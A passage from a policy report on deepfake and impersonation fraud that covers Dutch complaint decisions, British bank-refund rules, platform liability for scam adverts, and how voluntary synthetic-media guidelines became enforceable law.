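| Singapore | None | Phishing, and a bank or telecoms company failed in a duty | The woman |
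| Australia | The complaints body's limits | A bank, telecoms company or platform failed in a duty | The woman, unless she shows a failure |
| US | None for unauthorised payments reported in time | Somebody else made the payment | The woman |

### Two claims that failed in the Netherlands

Two 2026 decisions by Kifid, the Dutch financial complaints body, show how claims over authorised payments fail under the current EU rules. In both cases, fraudsters impersonated somebody official by phone. Nobody alleged a deepfake, but a forged face would probably not have changed the result, because Kifid considered whether the customers had approved the payments, not how convincing the lie was.

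In the larger case, which Kifid (2026) decided on appeal in May, a couple lost €59,000, part of their pension. On New Year's Eve 2024 a man claiming to work for their bank, SNS, told them somebody was trying to take €1,200 from their account. He persuaded them to install software that let him see their screen and to raise their daily limit to €80,000. The bank's fraud department stopped the first transfer, of €33,500. On the fraudster's instructions, one of the couple then phoned the bank and said the money was for a camper van. The bank released the transfer, and the couple made two more that day.

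The couple argued that the bank should have noticed the raised limit, the emptied savings deposit and payments far larger than any they had made before. The appeal committee replied that all of this was consistent with buying a camper van. The bank had to carry out an authorised payment unless it knew of the fraud or had serious indications of it. The committee acknowledged that decisions under the present law don't always do justice to such victims.

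In January, Kifid (2026) rejected the smaller claim, for €4,950 against ABN AMRO. The caller had claimed to work for Geldmaat, a cash-machine company owned by several Dutch banks. The customer argued that she had never truly consented because she thought she was following a real employee's instructions. Kifid answered that consent means approving the payment in the way the bank and customer have agreed, which she had done in the app. It added that a bank's duty to investigate depends on what it actually knew, not on what it should have known. Under that test, a bank that checks less carefully has a narrower duty to investigate.

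Dutch banks also have a voluntary scheme for refunding people deceived by fake bank staff. ABN AMRO refused the woman because her caller had impersonated Geldmaat, not the bank. SNS refused the couple partly because their money went to an account at another bank, not to a supposed "safe account" at SNS. Kifid held that it couldn't force either bank to give a goodwill refund. DutchNews' *Banks demand action from Meta, TikTok as fraud losses hit €26m* (2026) reports that banks refunded just over 45% of losses to this kind of fraud in 2025.

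The planned EU rule might have helped the couple if the call had appeared to come from their bank's number, though SNS could have argued that the camper-van story was gross negligence. The rule wouldn't have helped the woman, because Geldmaat wasn't her bank.

### When the account is in somebody else's name

None of these refund schemes helps the person whose name is on the account that received the money, because that person didn't make a payment. A Dutch tenant whose passport scan was used to open an account at ABN AMRO may learn about it only when the police call or a fraud victim demands money from them. Someone whose name a criminal used to borrow money may first learn of the loan from a debt collector.

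People don't owe money on a loan they never agreed to, so the lender should bear the loss. But the victim has to convince the lender that they never applied, and a forged face makes this harder, because the lender has a selfie that its software matched to the victim's genuine passport. Running the comparison again would only repeat the mistake. The phone, postal address and internet connection used for the application are better evidence of who applied.

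To clear their record, victims usually have to report the crime to the police, write to every company that dealt with the impostor, and check later that their credit file is correct. In the EU, people can use data-protection law to ask a company for the data it holds about them and have errors corrected, normally within a month. In the United States, a credit bureau must block fraudulent entries within four business days of receiving an official identity-theft report, proof of identity and a list of the entries. Companies must also give victims copies of the impostor's applications. People can freeze their credit file for free, which stops most new lenders from seeing it, and parents can do this for young children.

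These American rights protect victims best when the impostor used their whole identity. In synthetic identity fraud, the false debts may be in a separate credit file under the invented name, so the victim's file can show no sign of the fraud until a lender notices that two people use the same Social Security number. Victims can sometimes sue a company that handled their data carelessly, but there is generally no fixed payment for the weeks they spend on letters and phone calls.

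### Does making banks pay reduce fraud?

The main argument for making banks pay is that it gives them a reason to prevent fraud. Suppose a bank can phone customers before they send a large sum to a new recipient, at a cost of £10 a call. One such payment in 1,000 is a £60,000 fraud, and the call stops half of these. Each call then prevents an average loss of

0.001 × 0.5 × £60,000 = £30

The calls are worth making, but a bank saves nothing by making them if it bears none of the loss. If it bears half, it saves £15 a call, which gives it a reason to phone. Sharing the loss also gives the bank that receives the money a reason to improve its checks. Under the British rules, a bank that accepts a forged selfie may have to pay half of what victims lose through the forger's account, a much more direct incentive than the remote possibility of a fine.

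The British results are encouraging. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of this fraud was about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Prevention, claims handling and reporting cost an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses, but the banks' total refund bill stayed about the same because there was less fraud.

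The fall may be partly an illusion. The rules applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and victims of long-running scams had not yet reported them when Frontier Economics collected its data. The rise in losses that UK Finance reported for 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because UK Finance counts cases when banks close them, and many of the scams were older. Frontier Economics also found that fraud fell most at the firms that had the most before, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* calls a clear sign that the incentives work. But firms with unusually bad figures in one year often improve the next year anyway. The interviews and surveys in which firms said the rules had led them to add new controls are probably better evidence.

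The main objection is that customers who expect a refund will be careless. There is little sign of this so far. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms returned 88% of the money in eligible claims in the first 18 months and rejected only 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of carelessness, because proving gross negligence over a small claim may cost a bank more than paying it. Only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the policy, so carelessness could still become a problem as awareness grows.

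Banks also pass fraud costs on to their customers. DutchNews reports that Dutch banks recover them through account fees, which rose by more than 10% last year. British firms refunded £249.6 million in the year to March 2026, or roughly £4.50 for each adult in the country. That seems a fair price for insurance against a loss that can wipe out a pension, especially when most people can't recognise a good forged face. The EU's plan to cover only scams that impersonate banks makes some sense, because a bank can do more to protect its phone numbers than a customer's relatives can to protect theirs. But a bank has the same chance of spotting a suspicious payment whoever the caller pretends to be, so the British approach seems better.

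### Should platforms pay for fraudulent adverts?

The Dutch banking association says about 70% of online scams start on social media, and its chair called the fight against them "a losing battle" without the platforms' help. Meta responded that it had removed 159 million fraudulent adverts and 10.9 million criminal accounts in 2025, and TikTok said it removes 97.7% of illegal content before anyone reports it. None of these figures measures how many fraudulent adverts people saw. DutchNews cites the British financial regulator, which found more than 1,000 illegal adverts on Meta's platforms in one week.

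On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from such adverts. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions AI-made imitations of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment, a method much like that of the fake Mark Carney newscasts. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover, but the money would go to the EU budget, not to people who lost their savings.

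Under the planned EU payment rules, a platform that knows about illegal content and doesn't remove it promptly would have to compensate the bank for refunding a customer defrauded through that content. This would apply only to refunds for unauthorised payments and for impersonation of the customer's own bank. If a fake newscast persuades somebody to transfer money to a false investment firm, the bank usually owes no refund, so the platform owes the bank nothing. The platform could have to pay if the victim instead typed card details into a fraudulent page and the criminals used the card themselves.

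Platforms can fairly object that they never hold the stolen money, and that heavy liability would lead them to reject honest advertisers too. But they earn money from the adverts and can check who is paying for them. The planned rules require very large platforms to ask anyone advertising regulated financial services for proof of authorisation, and to refuse those who don't provide it. This should stop crude investment adverts. It will work less well against adverts that look like news reports, because the platform first has to recognise that the advert is selling an investment.

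In Britain, banks pay for refunds and platforms contribute nothing. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the Payment Systems Regulator promises to report on which platforms fraudsters use most, and to consult in December 2026 on collecting this data every year. The data could show where the frauds begin, but the regulator's planned changes don't include making platforms share the cost.

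## Which proposed guidelines have become enforceable rules?

Lawmakers have turned some of the voluntary advice on forged faces into enforceable rules, mostly for companies that a regulator can find. Few of these rules stop the person who makes the forgery. Companies, research institutes and police have published this advice since 2021. Meta and TikTok have both supported voluntary guidelines on AI-made media, but neither pays for refunds to fraud victims in Britain.

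### Who wrote the guidelines, and for whom

The guidelines closest to the subject come from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, news organisations, universities and campaign groups. Its draft for public comment, *Synthetic Media Code of Conduct* (2022), would have had supporters declare that "we will operate in an ethical and responsible way". The final version, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), is no longer called a code, and its supporters only "seek to advance" responsible behaviour. The softer wording may have made it easier for companies to join.

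The final version has 20 practices for people who build the tools, make media with them or distribute the results:

- Builders should make "best efforts" to put hidden marks in what their tools produce, and publish a policy on permitted uses.
- Creators should explain how they got consent from the people shown, except in reasonable art or satire, and disclose what is synthetic.
- Distributors should disclose synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it, and platforms should label, demote or remove content they know to be harmful.

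The Partnership's list of harms includes fraud and impersonating someone to gain privileges, which describes the ABN AMRO selfies well. But a bank that receives a selfie doesn't build, make or distribute synthetic media, so none of the practices apply to it.

Supporters of Partnership on AI's guidance have to submit a case study every year. *From Principles to Practices* (2024) reports on the first 11. The BBC used AI to hide the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. A narrator explained this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever one of them was on screen. The Canadian broadcaster CBC considered using AI to disguise a source but decided against it, partly because it thought audiences weren't familiar enough with synthetic media. Both decisions are defensible, but guidance that allows either would be hard to enforce.

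The case closest to fraud came from the dating app Bumble, where criminals create profiles with generated pictures. Bumble thought shared provenance data would solve its detection problem, but only if the whole industry adopted it. The video company D-ID offered one practical answer to the question of who can speak for the dead. When it made videos of people killed by domestic violence, it asked their families for consent and let them help write the scripts.

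Leibowicz and Cardona (2025) added separate recommendations for the Partnership in *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media*, based on cases from 18 supporters. They advise getting consent even when a person's pictures are already public. This is close to Kirkpatrick's view that publishing a picture doesn't permit every use of it. They also recommend regular compliance reports, appeal procedures and internal audits, and suggest that organisations consider outside verification where the stakes are high.

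The Dutch Rathenau Instituut and its German and Czech partners wrote *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) for the European Parliament. They reviewed research and policy, interviewed nine experts, and sorted possible measures by whether they addressed the technology or a deepfake's creators, circulation, targets or audience. They warned against regulating AI alone, because 3D animation can produce much the same pictures.

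Five years later, several of the study's options are law. The draft AI Act required the users of deepfake tools, but not the suppliers, to label the results. The study proposed extending the duty to suppliers, and the final Act does so. The study also suggested banning some uses, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and the EU has now banned nudifier apps. Another option was to make platforms remove deepfakes that victims report and let uploaders appeal, and the Digital Services Act contains much of this for illegal content. But lawmakers didn't classify deepfake tools in general as high-risk, which would have required their suppliers to assess risks and keep documentation.

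Europol's advice to police, *Facing reality?* (2022), draws on workshops with more than 80 law-enforcement experts. Three years before the ABN AMRO accounts, it listed fooling banks' identity checks among the crimes that deepfakes can assist. Riehle, who summarised the report for the EU criminal-law journal eucrim, writes that police, online services and other organisations should adopt policies on deepfakes and invest in detection, and that new laws should set guidelines and enforce compliance.

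Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025) is more practical and asks police forces to monitor and label attempts to fool biometric systems. Forces have no unified system for reporting these attacks and code them differently, according to Biometric Update's *Europol publishes guidance on preventing presentation attacks*. A common code would help because fraud statistics rarely record forged faces. But the Europol report concentrates on presentation attacks at the camera. A code limited to those would miss selfies injected into the system or uploaded as files, and one of those methods probably explains the ABN AMRO case.

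The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It covers AI in general and calls on governments to make sure that harm caused by AI systems is investigated and put right. The recommendation isn't binding, so a victim of identity fraud can't take a government to court for ignoring it.

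### What academics propose

Many academic proposals combine the same few measures. Gazis and colleagues, for example, conclude that detection, provenance data and institutional accountability have to work together. In 2025 Romero-Moreno argued for a single international approach with common technical standards, based on a UN resolution about safe and trustworthy AI.

The 2026 article by Romero-Moreno divides regulation into control at the source (such as rules on biometric data), control over distribution by platforms, and liability afterwards. It mainly argues that the law should move from removing harmful content after publication to verifying identities beforehand.

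That article cites a judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice has already imposed a duty of this kind. A user's advert on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace site falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her real photographs and phone number. In December 2025 the court held that such a site must identify adverts containing sensitive personal data before it publishes them, and then check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent.

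The photographs were genuine, but the reasoning seems to cover forged ones too. It probably wouldn't help against the fake newscasts of Mark Carney, because a politician's apparent investment tip isn't sensitive data in the legal sense.

Romero-Moreno also warns of a 12-month gap in the AI Act between the new bans of December 2026 and the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027. The postponed rules wouldn't have covered a bank's face matching anyway, because the Act's high-risk category excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be.

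### Advice to researchers who publish their tools

Criminals can easily use face-swapping research because researchers often publish their code. The Partnership on AI counts academic researchers and open-source developers as builders, so its practices on hidden marks apply to them. It asks them to make synthetic media as easy to detect forensically as possible, "without stifling innovation in photorealism". These aims conflict because more realistic faces usually have fewer visible flaws.

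Nightingale and Farid, whose participants couldn't tell StyleGAN2's faces from real ones, gave stronger advice in the same paper. They asked developers to consider whether a technology's risks outweigh its benefits and, if so, not to develop it just because they can. Otherwise, they recommended building in safeguards such as robust watermarks. They also questioned the habit of releasing code without restriction.

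Watermarking works best when the developer keeps control of the software. If a separate step in a public program adds the watermark, a user can delete that step. A mark that the model itself has learned to produce is harder to remove, although a user can still do so by retraining the model. In a case summarised in Partnership on AI's *How Google's research informed its approach to direct disclosure*, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn says that offenders have retrained image models released by well-intentioned developers. Thorn therefore wants the sites that host models to remove those that can produce child sexual abuse material.

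Researchers also have to decide whether to publish detectors. The Rathenau Instituut considered restricting access to the newest ones, because forgers can test their pictures against them. But restriction also shuts out fact-checkers, small banks and researchers who could find the detector's faults. A reasonable compromise is to publish test results, including error rates for different groups, and give the software only to people with a good reason to use it. This would delay forgers, and people without access wouldn't have to rely on the supplier's word.

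### Six shared principles and five tests

These guidelines differ in audience and detail, but most of what they ask for falls under six principles:

- **Consent:** people should agree before someone uses their face.
- **Disclosure:** viewers should know when a face is synthetic.
- **Traceability:** a file should carry evidence of where it came from.
- **Duty to check:** whoever relies on a face or publishes it should take reasonable steps to find out whether it is genuine.
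- **Accountability:** organisations should explain their decisions and answer for failures.
- **Redress:** victims should be able to get a forgery removed, their records corrected or their money back.

Consent means little for an invented face, since there is nobody to ask. The other five principles still apply.

A principle becomes enforceable only if it requires a specific party to do something that an outsider can check. Five tests help show how enforceable each principle is: whether it names who must act, whether compliance can be checked, whether anyone checks, whether there is a penalty, and whether the penalty reaches the offender.

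The Partnership's practices pass the first test fairly well, because they assign duties by role. They do worse on the second, since it is hard to prove that a company didn't "seek to" do something. They fail the third and fourth, because the Partnership "will not be auditing or certifying organizations" and can't fine anyone. It can only insist that supporters write their case studies. Europol's advice names the police but carries no penalty either. Most of the Rathenau study consists of options for lawmakers, so it was never meant to bind anyone by itself.

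Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House show how much the second test matters. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments, including one to develop ways of marking AI-made images and sound, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered them for each of the 16 companies, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on only 363 of the 480 answers (76%), and vague wording was a main reason they disagreed on the rest.

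After the team had settled those disagreements, it found that the average company met 53% of the requirements. The average score for marking was 92%, but half the companies got the full score only because they made no image or audio models and so had nothing to mark. Among the eight that did make them, the average was about 84%. Six of those eight got the full score, and Apple got zero.

Even the 84% score measures only published evidence of the right steps, not how many marks survive when someone reposts a picture. Nor does it show that the promises caused those steps. The six companies with perfect scores were all on the steering committee of C2PA, the provenance standard's industry group, and might have marked their output anyway. The commitments included no monitoring mechanism, so outside researchers had to check them using only what companies chose to publish.

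The table applies the tests to a leading example of a binding rule for each principle.

| Principle | Binding rule | Who must act? | Can compliance be checked? | Who checks? | Penalty? | Does it reach the forger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | English ban on creating sexual deepfakes | Anyone | Yes, if the picture comes to light | Police, usually after a complaint | Yes | Yes, if police can find them |
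| Disclosure | EU AI Act's labelling duty | Deployers | Yes, the label is visible | National authorities | Yes | Rarely, since fraudsters don't label |
| Traceability | EU AI Act's marking duty | Providers | Yes, with the right detector | National authorities | Yes | Only through a tool that adds marks |
| Duty to check | Anti-money-laundering law | Banks | Partly, since it seldom mentions faces | Bank supervisors | Yes | It can keep them out of an account |
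| Accountability | EU Digital Services Act's yearly audits | Very large platforms | Yes | Outside auditors and the European Commission | Yes | No |
| Redress | British refund rules | Banks | Yes, from claims data | Payment Systems Regulator | Yes | No, banks pay instead |

Every principle has become a binding rule somewhere, but these rules come from different legal systems, and some are narrow. England's ban covers only intimate pictures. A general rule on consent, such as the one in Denmark's bill on likeness rights, isn't yet in force. The accountability rule applies only to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it doesn't cover a small company that sells a face-swapping app.

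These rules do little for a Dutch tenant whose passport scan a criminal used at ABN AMRO. The tenant's face never appeared in a sexual image or a public post, and they made no payment that a bank could refund. They are left with the bank's duty to check customers' identities, which the law imposes mainly to prevent money laundering, and the right to have false records corrected.

### Why many forgers escape the rules

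Marking and labelling duties fall on people who obey the law. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 forgers who apply to a bank use tools that add a watermark. Once the bank starts to catch them, some will change tools. If 20 of those 30 switch to tools without watermarks, the bank can catch at most 10 forgers this way, even if every company the law covers fully complies.

Marking is still worthwhile. In another of the cases that the Partnership on AI collected, Riana Pfefferkorn and Caroline Meinhardt of Stanford discuss AI-made child abuse images, whose makers have little reason to disclose anything. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt still want the builders of AI tools to include marks, because moderators, researchers and police can use them. Marks can help against fraud too, since some criminals are careless about which tools they use.

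Open tools are harder to regulate because there may be no company responsible for them. OpenAI shut down its Sora video app in March 2026, but Romero-Moreno points out that people can still use open systems such as Open-Sora 2.0, whose developers reported training it for about $200,000. A regulator can order a company that runs a service to block certain requests or mark its output, but an order to the developer of an open model doesn't affect copies people have already made. Regulators can still act against sites that host models and people who sell ready-made services to criminals, though this would mainly hinder forgers who can't install the software themselves.

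Many offenders are also hard to prosecute because they work from other countries. Biometric Update's *Generative AI lowering barrier to digital crime* (2025) reports Europol's assessment that criminal networks now operate globally and use AI tools that need little technical skill. The Rathenau Instituut noted in 2021 that no binding global agreement dealt with information conflicts and disinformation. Fraud is better covered, because the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention requires its members, now about 80 countries, to criminalise computer-related forgery and fraud and to help one another investigate. But Russia and China aren't members, and a request for evidence can take months, while stolen money can leave an account in minutes.

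Romero-Moreno instead proposes adding information about biometric checks to standard bank payment messages, so that banks could block, in real time, payments to countries without adequate checks. Banks could then stop the money without anyone having to catch the offender.

A complete block could do a lot of harm to honest people, though. Suppose customers send 100,000 payments a month to such a country and 200 of them go to fraudsters. The block would stop those 200 payments along with 99,800 honest ones, many of them presumably to relatives. It also wouldn't have stopped the fraudsters who used the ABN AMRO accounts, because the Netherlands would surely count as compliant. Delaying large payments to new recipients would hurt fewer people and would also work for payments within a country.

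Other rules fail because police and regulators mostly respond to complaints, and victims who never learn of a forgery can't complain. The Rathenau Instituut proposed national advisory bodies to help victims remove deepfakes, identify the people who made them, go to court and get psychological support. These bodies would help somebody whose forged picture is on social media, but not somebody who doesn't know that a false account exists. Lawmakers could borrow NIST's requirement to notify people at a confirmed address and apply it to any bank that discovers a false account. Police could ask for a delay if a letter would alert a suspect.

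A regulator also needs staff. In the AI Act, the EU left most enforcement of the labelling rules to national authorities, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming theirs. Take the earlier example of a face-swapping start-up whose maximum fine is €60,000. If the authority has so few staff that it catches only 1% of such companies a year, the expected fine is at most

0.01 × €60,000 = €600

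a year, which is probably less than the cost of adding a good watermark. Hiring enough inspectors to catch 10% would raise it to €6,000 without any change in the law. The 2021 study had recommended extra resources for data-protection authorities to deal with deepfakes, advice that is easy to accept in principle and expensive to follow.

### From voluntary practice to law

The best argument for voluntary guidelines is that they can become law later, as happened with Britain's refund rule. In 2016 the consumer group Which? formally complained that banks had too little reason to protect customers who were tricked into making payments. The Payment Systems Regulator got banks and consumer groups to draft a code, which took effect in May 2019. Banks that signed it promised to refund customers who had met certain standards of care.

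Signatories interpreted those standards differently, so a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on the bank. Banks that received the stolen money contributed very little to refunds. The regulator used these results to argue for a compulsory rule. Parliament ordered one in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the rule took effect in October 2024.

The compulsory rule corrected these faults with a gross-negligence test and by splitting refunds equally between the two banks. It also covers firms that never signed. The voluntary period had shown that refunds were workable and had revealed where the promises failed. But eight years passed between the complaint and the rule, and many victims in that time got nothing.

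The marking of AI-made pictures also moved from voluntary practice to law, but it is less certain that one led to the other. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA in February 2021. That April the European Commission proposed an AI Act that did not require the companies supplying the tools to mark their output, and the Rathenau study soon suggested adding that duty. The Partnership on AI asked builders for hidden marks in February 2023, and companies promised the White House something similar that July. The final AI Act followed in 2024 and included a marking duty for providers.

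The guidelines plausibly influenced the law, because the European Parliament commissioned the study and then helped negotiate the Act. But the order of events doesn't prove that they caused it, and public concern about ChatGPT and fake pictures probably had a large effect too. Voluntary marking also made the duty easier to defend, because a company can't easily argue that marks aren't technically feasible when its competitors already add them.

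Critics reply that companies use voluntary promises to delay regulation. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that this often happens, and says voluntary commitments should complement government rules, not replace them. A government that accepts promises instead of passing a law may lose years if nobody measures whether companies keep them.

In the British case, people could count the refunds and compare the banks, whereas the Partnership's supporters choose which case to describe and write the account themselves. These accounts give lawmakers practical examples, such as the BBC's captions, but little evidence of how often a practice fails.
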